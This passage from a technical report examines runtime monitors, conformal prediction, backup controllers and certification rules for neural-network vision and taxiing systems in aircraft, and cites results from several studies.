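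Designers can also use the network's own confidence score, though networks are often overconfident, or check whether the runway's position jumps from one image to the next. They can also use an ensemble, a set of networks trained for the same task, and have the monitor reject the output when the networks disagree. An ensemble misses errors that all its networks share, and it takes more computing power to train and run than a single network. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, compared two versions of the YOLO detector on the same runway images and found no clear correlation between how well their boxes fitted. This suggests that different designs go wrong on different images, which would help an ensemble catch errors. However, both detectors were very accurate on that dataset, so the comparison mostly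 concerns small errors.

### Results on ordinary landing images

The runway detector was wrong on 20.2% of the 2,212 ordinary test images. The rate is high partly because Dario and colleagues scored the detector strictly. To count as correct, a predicted box needed at least 70% overlap with the true one, and an image counted as wrong if the detector missed the runway or drew even one extra box.

They scored the monitors on three measures. Safety gain is the share of all images on which the detector is wrong and the monitor rejects its output. Residual hazard is the share on which the detector is wrong and the monitor accepts its output. Availability cost is the share on which the detector is right and the monitor rejects its output. The table leaves out safety gain, which is simply the drop in residual hazard from its value with no monitor. The second and last columns follow from their figures:

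| Monitors | Images rejected | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Range checks | 20.5% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 10.6% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Range checks and internal values | 27.7% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 40.8% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

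Together, the three monitors cut the residual hazard from 20.2% to 10.5%, but mainly by rejecting 40.8% of the images. Rejecting the same share at random would have cut it to 12.0%. The detector was still wrong on 17.7% of the images that all three monitors accepted, so an accepted output was only slightly more trustworthy than an unmonitored one.

The benefits of the separate monitors nearly add up, from which Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, but random rejections would add up in much the same way. The internal-value monitor was the most selective. About 38% of the images it rejected were errors, compared with 22% for the range checks and 21% for the image-property monitor, both barely above the overall error rate.

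This comparison makes the range checks look slightly worse than they are. The designers do not claim that the detector works outside the ODD, so rejecting its output there is correct even when the output is right. Some of the apparent loss of availability is therefore not a real loss. Inside the ODD, however, the other two monitors rejected correct results on about one image in five.

The image-property monitor also rejected 19.1% of unaltered images. If its cut-offs excluded the highest and lowest 1% of values for each property, and the properties were independent, it would reject about 8% of images like those in the training set. The test images show 79 runways, compared with 22 in training, so many of these images may really have been unfamiliar.

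### Results on altered images

Dario and colleagues then altered the same images with extra brightness, fog, random noise and two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. They left out the range checks because altering the pixels does not move the aircraft. The table shows five of the fifteen combinations.

| Alteration | Detector errors | Images rejected by the image-property monitor | Residual hazard, image properties | Residual hazard, internal values |
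| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise, mildest | 31.9% | 99.8% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Noise, strongest | 81.6% | 100% | 0.0% | 76.9% |
| Fog, medium | 26.1% | 78.6% | 6.2% | 20.4% |
| Defocus blur, medium | 42.1% | 100% | 0.0% | 32.7% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 19.4% | 32.7% | 32.6% |

Under the strongest noise, four out of five outputs were wrong, and the image-property monitor caught every error by rejecting every image. That was the right response, but rejection is less clearly right in medium fog, where the monitor rejected 79% of images even though the error rate was only about six percentage points higher than on ordinary images. Dario and colleagues consider such rejections acceptable because these conditions are rare, but how rare they are depends on the airport. Adding foggy images to the training set could also widen the range of properties it covers.

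The monitor also missed the damage from medium frosted blur, which nearly doubled the detector's error rate. It rejected 19.4% of these images, almost the same share as for unaltered images, evidently because the blur left the four properties mostly within their usual ranges. But it rejected every image under medium defocus blur, so testing only one kind of blur could easily have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

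The internal-value monitor did badly under the strongest noise. It caught only about one error in 17, and just 36% of the images it rejected were errors, compared with 82% of all the images, so random rejection would have done better. This is possibly because the monitor examines the values behind each box the detector draws, and if noise hides the runway and the detector draws no box, there may be nothing to examine. Dario and colleagues suggest that monitors of this kind are more sensitive to disturbances because they depend on the network that the disturbance affects. They recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images first and using the internal values to judge the rest. They conclude that availability is still too low for use in safety-critical systems.

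### Unfamiliar and wrong are different

Researchers often test a monitor by counting how many images it correctly sorts into familiar and unfamiliar. Guérin and colleagues argue that this is the wrong test because a monitor's purpose is to stop wrong outputs. Their first objection is that "unfamiliar" has no clear boundary. When they brightened a set of photographs in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2% and 37.9%, with no clear point at which the photographs became unfamiliar. An error, by contrast, is easy to define for any image with a known answer.

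They also measured how much a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would help. They simulated one by rejecting every image they knew came from an unfamiliar set. They tested 54 scenarios, combining two types of network with 27 sets of unfamiliar images. Some sets showed kinds of object that the network had never learned, some had changed brightness or blur, and some contained tiny changes designed to fool the network.

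The perfect detector caught less than 93% of the errors in the median scenario even for new kinds of object, which should be the easiest case because every output on them is wrong by definition. It missed the errors on familiar images because it accepted those images. For the other kinds of change, it caught a smaller share of the errors and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

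The share of errors that a detector of unfamiliar images catches could be far lower in service than in these tests, because unfamiliar images would be much rarer. Suppose one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the network is always wrong on unfamiliar images and wrong on 1% of familiar ones. Out of 10,000 images, it gets about 101 wrong, and a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would catch one of those errors. The detector could still be useful, since that error may be the most dangerous of the 101. But good results at detecting unfamiliar images are weak evidence that few errors get through.

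The choice of test can also affect which monitor looks best. When Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, the results depended on whether they counted unfamiliar images or errors. For example, a box monitor caught clearly more errors than the others, but its results on unfamiliar images did not show this advantage. Guérin and colleagues set the other monitors' thresholds using the test answers, which are unavailable in service, so real monitors might do worse. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose such thresholds, also judges monitors by whether they reject wrong predictions.

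### When detection cannot be learned

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is hard because the training data contain no examples of what the monitor has to reject. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) examined when a learning method can succeed despite this. They call detection learnable if the method's error approaches the lowest possible error as the number of familiar examples grows. This must hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration, however common the unfamiliar data are.

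They proved that this is impossible in general when familiar and unfamiliar data overlap. Suppose that a monitor uses only brightness, that familiar images are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and unfamiliar ones from 8 to 18, and that the monitor accepts everything up to a threshold $t$ between 8 and 10. If a share $\alpha$ of the images in service is unfamiliar, the monitor's error rate is

$$R(t) = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{10-t}{10} + \alpha\,\frac{t-8}{10}$$

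The best threshold is 10 if fewer than half the images are unfamiliar and 8 if more than half are. The training images all lie between 0 and 10, and however many are collected, they can't be used to estimate $\alpha$, the fraction of images that are unfamiliar, or where the unfamiliar images begin. If the unfamiliar images ran from 2 to 12, a threshold of 10 would accept 80% of them.

Fang and colleagues showed that detection can be impossible to learn even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. For example, if no training image has a brightness between 4 and 5, images in that range might be familiar but rare, or they might be unfamiliar. A method that always guesses one way will be wrong in some cases. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that a lack of overlap doesn't guarantee learnability even under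 a weaker definition of it, which lets the number of examples needed depend on the data.

Both papers also identify conditions under which detection is learnable. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that it is learnable in their weaker sense if every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance $\tau$ from all the familiar ones. The monitor can then accept everything within $\tau$ of a training example. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and with enough examples it accepts nearly all the familiar ones. Fang and colleagues found that detection is learnable for images that differ clearly in both content and style, but they warn against expecting one method to work everywhere.

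These theorems concern the worst case, so a monitor may do well on the particular changes an aircraft meets. But it's hard to see how developers could establish a known gap for landing images. Fog thickens gradually, so some foggy images will be arbitrarily close to clear ones. A painted strip changes few pixels, so by most simple measures of distance, an image with a strip is closer to the same image without it than to an ordinary image of another runway. Developers might find a better measure inside a network, where similar scenes can have similar values even if their pixels differ, but they would have to show that the gap exists there.

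### Looking for runway features inside a pretrained network

Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, built a monitor that checks whether a neural network has found features of a runway. They started from DINOv2-S, a vision model pretrained on a general collection of about 142 million images, and trained it further to locate a runway's four corners. On test images, the trained network's median error was 1.9 pixels, compared with 3.2 for the same design trained only on runway images.

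The model divides an image into 256 square patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. Individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning, so Valentin and colleagues looked for recurring patterns among them. They found 512 patterns, and combining at most eight of them approximates any patch well. Some patterns appear on threshold markings or the edges of the tarmac, and others on the textures of a particular simulator.

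Valentin and colleagues separated "contentful" patterns from "stylistic" ones automatically by measuring how often each pattern appeared in images from four of the sources in LARD 2.0. For each pattern, they divided the standard deviation of the four frequencies by their average. A pattern that appears on 5%, 5%, 6% and 4% of patches has a ratio of 0.14, while one that appears on 18%, 1%, 1% and 0% has a ratio of 1.5. They labelled the half of the patterns with the lower ratios contentful and the other half stylistic. They estimated that about 82% of the network's reliance was on contentful patterns.

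That is reassuring, but the figure was 80% for the network without pretraining, which made much larger errors. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that reliance on contentful patterns therefore can't explain the difference in accuracy. The labels also depend on the image sources. If all four sources show clear skies, a pattern that responds to clear sky will look contentful.

The monitor itself is a short formula. Let $a_j$ be 1 if pattern $j$ is present in the parts of the image the network relies on, and 0 if it is absent. The monitor's estimate that the image is usable is

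$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_j \beta_j a_j)}}, \qquad b \le 0,\quad \beta_j \ge 0$$

Because $b$ can't be positive and the weights $\beta_j$ can't be negative, the monitor treats an image as untrustworthy by default, and each pattern it finds can only raise the estimate. With invented values of $b=-3$ and three patterns with weights of 2, 2 and 1.5, the estimate is 5% if none is present and 92% if all three are. Training pushed most weights to zero. In the highlighted version, 34 of the 512 patterns remained, 78% of them contentful. An engineer can look at all 34, which is much easier than inspecting millions of weights.

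This monitor scored 0.96 on AUROC, which *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines as a probability. Here, the score means that the monitor gives a randomly chosen usable image a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unusable one 96% of the time, with ties counting as half. Guessing would score 0.5.

The share of unusable images that the monitor catches depends on where the designers set the threshold, so a score of 0.96 does not mean that it catches 96% of them. If the values inside the brackets of the formula followed normal distributions with the same spread for usable and unusable images, a monitor with a score of 0.96 would catch about 56% of unusable images with false alarms on 1% of usable ones. The real distributions may be different, so this is only a rough guide.

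The test data are a bigger limitation. Valentin and colleagues made the unusable test images by cropping all four runway corners out of ordinary ones, and they used the same kind of image to fit the monitor's weights. The result shows that 34 patterns are enough to tell whether a runway is properly in view, but not whether the monitor can detect a wrong measurement when the runway is in view. An image with a painted side strip contains threshold markings and tarmac edges, so the monitor might well accept it.

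Pretraining probably makes the model more accurate on unfamiliar runways, but the study reports the monitor's results only for the pretrained version, so it is unknown how much pretraining improves detection.

### Conformal prediction

A monitor can also use a range instead of a single estimate. Conformal prediction turns a network's output into a range that contains the true value with a chosen probability. It works for any network, even a badly designed one, but developers need a calibration set of labelled examples that they didn't use for training.

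Suppose that the taxiing network's distance errors on nine calibration images, in order of size, are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 1.0, 1.4 and 3.1 metres, and the developers want a range that is right 80% of the time. With $n$ calibration errors and a permitted failure rate of $\alpha$, the rule is to take the error at position

$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here $k$ is $0.8 \times 10 = 8$, and the eighth error is 1.4 metres. For a new image, the developers report the network's estimate plus or minus 1.4 metres.

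This holds because, if the new image comes from the same source as the other nine, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. In eight of those places, the error is no larger than 1.4 metres. The argument does not depend on how the network works or on the shape of the error distribution.

Zouzou and colleagues applied the method to boxes around runways. A box that cuts off a corner of the runway can cause problems in the next stage of a landing system, even if it overlaps the runway well. They calculated a separate margin for each of the four sides, allowing each side a failure rate of 7.5% so that the total could not exceed 30%. The enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 73.9% to 77.1% of cases, depending on the detector and the type of margin. This is above the 70% target, as expected, because a box that fails on two sides counts as only one failure.

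The average margins ranged from 7 to 12 pixels. Zouzou and colleagues also calculated a detection score in which a box counts only if it contains the entire runway. This score rose from about 1% to between 53% and 57%, while the usual score fell by no more than about four percentage points. This is a real improvement, but a method that may cut off part of the runway three times in ten is far from reliable enough for landing. A lower failure rate requires wider margins, and a fixed margin of 7 pixels on each side already triples the width of the box around a distant runway only 7 pixels wide.

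Lowering $\alpha$ also requires more data. The position $k$ can't be larger than $n$, so $n$ must be at least $1/\alpha - 1$. A range that fails only once in a billion cases would need almost a billion calibration images, the same obstacle that limits failure-free testing.

The guarantee fails under distribution shift because a new error is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. If the aircraft taxis on runways where the network follows a strip 6 metres from the centreline, the range of plus or minus 1.4 metres will miss the true position every time. If such runways make up 20% of flights and the range still works 80% of the time on the others, overall coverage falls to 64%. Zouzou and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only if the calibration data match the conditions of use, and they report no test in which the two differ. They mention variants designed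 to tolerate shift, but these cover only shifts that someone has described or limited in advance.

The guarantee is also an average over all cases. A range that contained the true value for every wide runway but for no narrow ones would still have 80% coverage if one runway in five were narrow. The simplest version of conformal prediction also gives no warning of likely errors, because its range is equally wide for every image. To serve as a monitor, the range has to widen on difficult images so that the aircraft can reject estimates whose range is too wide. Developers could achieve this by combining conformal prediction with an ensemble, as Zouzou and colleagues suggest, but the ensemble's members would have to disagree on the difficult images.

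### How many alarms are real

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms if the condition it detects is rare. Suppose that one landing in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and that a monitor catches 95% of these and gives a false alarm on 1% of the others. Over a million landings, this gives:

| | Landings | Alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 95 |
| Familiar | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

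Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are real, so pilots who had seen many of them would have good reason to doubt the next one.

Even if the monitor caught every unfamiliar landing, only 0.99% of its alarms would be real. The false-alarm rate matters much more, and would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 10,500 for half the alarms to be real. By the $3/n$ rule, testers would need more than 30,000 familiar landings in a row without a false alarm to show that a monitor achieves this rate. The image-property monitor on the runway detector rejected almost one in five of the ordinary images that the detector got right.

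These rates are per landing, and a monitor that checks every image has many more chances to make an error. With 600 images per approach and an independent 1% false-alarm rate on each, 99.8% of landings would have at least one false alarm. Requiring three alarms in a row would cut this to about 0.06%, and an unfamiliar runway that stays in view for the whole approach would still trigger the monitor. But false alarms can also persist, for example when a low sun pushes the brightness out of range for the entire approach, so the real figure would be somewhere between 0.06% and 99.8%.

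The lack of an alarm is more informative than an alarm. Only five of the 989,906 landings without an alarm are unfamiliar, or about one in 198,000, so the monitor makes undetected unfamiliar landings about 20 times rarer. This is useful if responding to an alarm causes little disruption. If every alarm made the crew abandon the landing and climb away for another attempt, an airline would do this needlessly once in every hundred landings. Most passengers and pilots would not notice if the aircraft just switched to another source of position data.

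## Handing control to a backup after an alarm

When a monitor rejects a network's output, the aircraft loses a measurement or command, and something else has to replace it while the aircraft still has room to recover. In run-time assurance, a trusted switch hands control from an untrusted controller, such as a neural network, to a simpler backup. This is meant to let engineers put a network on an aircraft without first proving that the network itself is safe.

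### The controller, the monitor, the switch and the backup

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues (2021), in *ASTM F3269*, trace the idea of switching to a backup controller to the simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998 and Lui Sha applied to aerospace in 2001. A complicated controller normally flies the aircraft because it performs better. A second controller, simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly, serves as the backup. A monitor continually checks the complicated controller's command, the aircraft's motion, or both. A switch passes on the complicated controller's command if the monitor finds no problem, and the backup's command otherwise.

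The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system has the same parts, with a human pilot as the untrusted controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a flight in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out while turning at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. The system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

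The monitor has to switch before the danger arrives. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer stop. If a vehicle is heading straight for an obstacle at distance $d$ with speed $v$, and the backup can slow it at a rate $a$, it can recover only while

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} \le d$$

For a simple vehicle, engineers can calculate in advance the states from which the backup can recover. For a more complex vehicle, the onboard computer can keep simulating the backup's manoeuvre from the current state and switch when the simulated path comes too close to danger. The F-16 system does this with a stored map of the terrain. The simulation is less reliable for longer manoeuvres.

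ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), the current version of the standard F3269, turns this design into requirements, mainly for uncrewed aircraft. The standards organisation ASTM first published it in 2017. It sets two limits. Crossing the inner one triggers the backup, and crossing the outer one means that the whole arrangement has failed. Designers must also work out where the arrangement applies:

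$$D = D_{\text{monitor}} \cap D_{\text{backup}}$$

$D_{\text{monitor}}$ is the set of conditions in which some monitor can detect when the network misbehaves, and $D_{\text{backup}}$ is the set in which some backup can keep the aircraft safe. The aircraft may use the network only in conditions that belong to both sets. For example, if the monitor works day and night but the backup needs daylight, the network may steer only by day.

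### Five seconds to the edge of the runway

ASTM requires designers to quantify every delay between the sensor's input and the end of the recovery. Suppose an aircraft taxis at 10 metres per second and drifts away from the centreline at an angle of 10 degrees. It moves sideways at $10\sin 10°$, or about 1.7 metres per second. Boeing's limit for its taxiing network is 1.5 metres from the centreline, and the runway's edge in one of the simulator studies is 10 metres from it. The aircraft would drift from that limit to the edge in 4.9 seconds.

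Detection, switching and braking all have to fit into those 8.5 metres. If the backup brakes without turning, the aircraft keeps drifting until it stops. With speed $v$, drift angle $\theta$ and braking rate $a$, the time left for detection and switching is

$$t = \frac{8.5}{v\sin\theta} - \frac{v}{2a}$$

The braking rates in this table are invented, with the lower one standing for a wet runway.

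| Speed | Braking rate | Time to the edge without braking | Time for detection and switching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 m/s | 3 m/s² | 4.9 s | 3.2 s |
| 10 m/s | 1.5 m/s² | 4.9 s | 1.6 s |
| 5 m/s | 3 m/s² | 9.8 s | 9.0 s |
| 5 m/s | 1.5 m/s² | 9.8 s | 8.1 s |

These times are for the middle of the aircraft. At the higher speed, a wheel two metres farther out reaches the edge more than a second earlier, which leaves less than half a second on the wet runway. Slowing down helps far more than better brakes do.

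### Tests on badly trained taxiing networks

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a taxiing demonstration by Collins Aerospace in which the backup could slow the aircraft as well as stop it. A lower speed shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, which avoids some needless stops on the runway.

Three monitors estimated the distance from the centreline without using the network. The preferred one added up velocity measurements from GPS. Another looked for the centreline in camera images with conventional edge and pattern detection, and the third added up accelerations from inertial sensors. A selector chose the estimate with the highest confidence. The inertial monitor was a last resort because its errors accumulate. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the position estimate off by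 half a metre after ten seconds and by 18 metres after a minute. A fourth monitor checked whether the images resembled the training data, to help the network resume control after a slowdown or stop.

Cofer's team deliberately trained networks poorly to test the monitors. One network learned only from morning images and taxied at 4 pm, and another learned only from afternoon images and taxied at noon. The monitors intervened both times and kept the aircraft safe. The team also used a formal specification to generate the selector and the component that ordered slowdowns, with a proof that both followed the specification. Cofer does not report how many runs, needless stops or missed departures there were, so the demonstration shows that the design can work but not how often it does.

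It is hard to set a monitor's limits without knowing where the network is weak. He, Schumann and Yu (2022), in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, used a statistical program to find the weaknesses of a taxiing network. The program runs the network in X-Plane, fits a model of how the result depends on the conditions, and concentrates further runs near the boundary between success and failure. Engineers then build the results into an onboard monitor that typically checks its rules once or ten times a second.

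With a limit of 40 feet (12 metres) from the centreline, the network's success rate was satisfactory only between about 9 am and 1 pm. He and colleagues also placed a black square on the images to imitate dirt on the lens. In many positions it did little harm, but near the horizon or close to the front wheel it created a high risk of failure. Their monitor compares the position of any dirt with a map of the high-risk regions, so it doesn't have to reject the network every time the lens is dirty.

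The drawback of this selectivity is that engineers must repeat the safety verification when they retrain the main controller, because retraining could move the regions of the dirt map where dirt matters. Hobbs and colleagues count avoiding this repetition as an advantage of run-time assurance, and a monitor that only checks the aircraft's position does avoid it.

One of the example rules in the 2022 work also shows how hard it is to time an alarm. To ignore brief glitches, it raises an alarm only if the heading error stays above a threshold, initially 10 degrees, for about ten seconds. Even at 5 metres per second, an aircraft heading 10 degrees off course moves 8.7 metres sideways in that time. If it starts 1.5 metres off the centreline and drifts outward, it is 10.2 metres away when the alarm sounds, already past the edge of a runway that extends 10 metres either side. Other rules might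 react sooner.

In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann (2023) added a second network that performed worse overall but was less sensitive to dirt. The monitor can switch to it when dirt covers a region that is critical for the first network. If neither network is suitable, a conventional backup takes over. To prevent rapid switching, one example rule requires that image quality has been poor for ten seconds and that the network taking over has been inactive for the previous 20. He and Schumann leave the problem of harmful jolts during switching to future work.

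### Planning so that the backup stays within reach

All of these designs need a backup that is safe when the alarm comes. A delivery drone that loses its obstacle detector could land immediately, but it might be over a road. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes a controller that plans for such cases before any alarm.

At every step, the controller calculates two plans. The normal plan uses the network's estimates. The fallback plan uses only measurements that stay reliable when the network fails, and it must end in a recovery set, a group of states where the vehicle can stay safe without the network. For the drone, this could mean sitting still on open ground. The controller changes the normal plan as little as possible, but it must not take a step that would put the recovery set out of reach. The drone might therefore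 take a slightly longer route past a field.

The controller allows for a chosen amount of error in the network's estimates. A larger allowance triggers the fallback less often but makes normal operation more cautious. Sinha and colleagues set the alarm threshold with conformal prediction, which gives a probability guarantee over a whole run instead of a single image.

A taxiing network trained in clear morning weather illustrates the need for a backup. In all 20 simulated runs, rain began after 20 seconds and the aircraft left the runway. Calibrating the alarm required some examples from the new conditions, though far fewer than the network's original training used, so the guarantee covers only the kind of change that the developers sampled. The guarantee also assumes that the backup's measurements are always accurate, but rain could affect them if they came from another optical sensor.

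### Demonstrations in flight

Ancel (2024) describes NASA tests of drones intended for cities. Onboard software, independent of the unassured autopilot, estimated risk during the flight. The drone could carry out an emergency procedure automatically, or the pilot could intervene. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) describes tests of learned controllers on drones that stood in for spacecraft. The X-62A's safety software, described earlier, also provides run-time assurance, but it alters the pilot's commands instead of switching to a separate controller.

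Collision avoidance requires a backup that can keep flying the aircraft. In a demonstration that Cofer (2023) describes in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a neural network and a conventional planner each proposed a route around an intruding aircraft. The run-time system predicted where both routes would lead and chose between them. The test cases included a deliberately defective network and a moving storm cell. This design is stronger than switching to the backup only after the network's route goes wrong, but it depends on correctly predicting what the intruder will do.

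### How much assurance the network still needs

The case for putting an unassured network behind a trusted switch is strongest in taxiing, because the aircraft can stop almost anywhere and GPS can measure its position without a camera. If the network mistakenly follows a painted strip, it does no harm as long as the monitor detects the error and the brakes work.

Using a backup moves the work of assurance to other components. Nagarajan and colleagues say that the monitor, switch and backup need the same level of assurance that the network's task would require. Cofer asks whether engineers can build a monitor and backup that are easier to verify than the network. In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Lazarus trained the component that decides when to switch, and it outperformed a hand-designed version in experiments. On an aircraft, that trained component would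 need the same kind of assurance that engineers couldn't provide for the network.

The monitor must also measure position accurately. In the dry 10-metre-per-second case, it must trigger the backup within 5.4 metres of the centreline to leave one second for detection and switching. If its position measurement could be wrong by 3 metres, it would have to trigger at a reading of 2.4 metres. It could then read 3 metres for an aircraft exactly on the centreline and raise a false alarm. If the monitor also measures drift, it can allow a larger offset when the aircraft is rolling parallel to the centreline.

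A monitor is not independent of the network if both use the same camera. Five of the eleven signals that He and colleagues used came from the network or its images, and none of the other six measured distance from the centreline. If the network measured its distance from a painted strip instead of the centreline, its estimates would look normal and the images would be bright and clear, so rules based on those signals might never raise an alarm. He and colleagues say a more realistic system would add GPS and runway maps. Even a separate GPS monitor can lose its independence, though, because in Cofer's taxiing design the conventional vision monitor could reset the GPS position. If that monitor's edge detection also picked out the strip, the reset would carry the same error into the GPS estimate.

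A backup that works on the ground may not be available in the air. High on an approach, an aircraft can abandon the landing and climb away without knowing the runway's position. Close to the ground, it may not have time to do this. At 70 metres per second on a 3-degree path, an aircraft descends at 3.7 metres per second. If detection and switching take one second and stopping the descent takes three more, it loses about 9 metres. Below that height, the wheels may touch the runway before the aircraft starts to climb. The backup could complete the landing instead, but it would need the runway's position, which the network was supposed to supply. The F-16 system has a similar limit, and its requirements forbid automatic recoveries during landing.

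Two safety functions can also require different manoeuvres. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) examines a learned autopilot for formation flight whose run-time assurance prevents both collisions and departures from a permitted area. Near the boundary, turning away from another aircraft could take the autopilot's own aircraft outside the area. ASTM requires a priority scheme for choosing between recoveries, such as taking the lowest-risk one.

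Frequent alarms are a problem even when every individual recovery is gentle. Suppose the backup fails once in 10,000 activations. If the monitor activates it once per 1,000 flight hours, backup failures occur once per 10 million hours. If false alarms raise this to one activation every 10 hours, failures occur once per 100,000 hours, although the backup itself is no worse. To reach one failure in a billion hours, activations would have to be rarer than one in 100,000 hours. (A false alarm on a calm day is probably easier to handle than a real emergency, so this is somewhat pessimistic.)

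The network still needs a certain reliability, or the backup will take over too often. ASTM warns designers not to use run-time assurance as a substitute for a well-designed main function, and tells them to set an acceptable false-alarm rate. Crews may also stop accepting a system that intervenes needlessly. Hobbs and colleagues report one pilot's view that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the F-16 system off. Its designers ranked avoiding harm and interference above preventing collisions, which makes sense because the system cannot prevent collisions when it is off.

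### The pilot as backup

Nagarajan and colleagues describe a safety pilot as the usual catch-all backup in flight tests of autonomous aircraft. They also give an example of a learning autopilot protected by both an automatic backup and a pilot who can disconnect the autopilot or take the controls directly.

ASTM's standard allows a human to act as the backup, but its example of ground collision avoidance treats the pilot as an unassured function. The standard notes that licensing does not fully address the ways people fail. On the 2016 F-16 flight, the instructor noticed the problem and correctly ordered the student to recover at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet, but was watching from another aircraft and could not take the controls. At the dive's average speed, the three calls spanned about four seconds.

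The F-16 system's timing is based partly on a 1995 study in which pilots flew towards the ground at different speeds and dive angles and began a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. From the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. Because the pilots were alert and expected to pull up, the figure reflects how late a prepared pilot is willing to act. It is little help in estimating how quickly a surprised pilot would notice a fault.

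In the taxiing example, a pilot has 3.2 seconds on a dry runway and 1.6 seconds on a wet one to notice the drift, decide that the network is wrong and start braking. A pilot who needs three seconds would succeed only on the dry runway. In the collision-avoidance proofs described earlier, the guarantee for the system that advises climbs and descents no longer held when a delay of up to three seconds was allowed.

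If the network fails without triggering an alarm, the pilot also has to notice the error. In clear daylight, a pilot looking out of the window would probably see that the aircraft was following a side strip. In fog, the pilot may see no more of the runway than the camera does, so the human backup can fail in the same conditions as the network.

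## What regulators and standards ask for before approval

How much evidence a regulator wants for a taxiing network depends on what could happen if the network steered wrongly. Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, which lists the ways each function can fail and the effect of each failure. The worst effect sets a design assurance level (DAL), and the level determines how thoroughly developers must check the software. Among other things, DO-178C, the current version of the airborne software standard, sets how much of the code the tests must exercise:

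| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Code that tests must exercise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | Every decision, with each condition in it shown to affect the outcome |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, serious injuries | Every decision, with each possible outcome |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | Every statement |
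| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | No set amount |

A level depends on the job the software does and is not a measured failure rate. The same network might be level D if it only suggested a heading to a pilot taxiing slowly, and level A if it steered the aircraft just after touchdown.

### Where the chain from requirement to code breaks

Under DO-178C, developers are normally expected to refine a requirement such as "stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline" into low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to work from. In a neural network, training replaces this step. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, describes the result as a low-level design that does not trace directly to what the function needs.

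The coverage rules in the table also stop being useful for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that a single test case can exercise 100% of a network. If a handwritten program had a separate routine for painted side strips and no test included them, a coverage report would show that the routine had never run. A network does the same multiplications whether or not the image contains a strip, so one picture of an ordinary runway covers all of the code.

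*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) attributes the problem to DO-178C's assumption that software is deterministic. This seems slightly wrong, because a network with frozen weights always gives the same output for the same image, apart from small rounding differences between processors. The difficulty is that reviewers have no written rule that determines the right output for each image, only labelled examples that cover a tiny share of the possible images.

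### The European proposal

EASA, the European regulator, first set out its expectations in two concept papers. The December 2021 paper covered Level 1 systems, which assist a person. The March 2024 paper added Level 2 systems, which make some decisions themselves under human oversight. Its examples include Daedalean's landing guidance and a Boeing automatic taxiing system.

The concept papers are guidance, but EASA can make them binding on a particular project. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is a special condition, an extra requirement for a design that the existing rules don't adequately cover. EASA issued it under its rules for small aeroplanes after an applicant proposed building a deep neural network into an aircraft system. The applicant had to show compliance with every applicable objective in the first concept paper.

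In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed regulation on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA presents it as a response to the requirements of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. According to EASA's account in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, organisations would have to define the conditions in which a system will operate and make sure that the training, validation and test data represent those conditions. They would also have to keep the three datasets independent, check data quality and labels, and record where the data came from.

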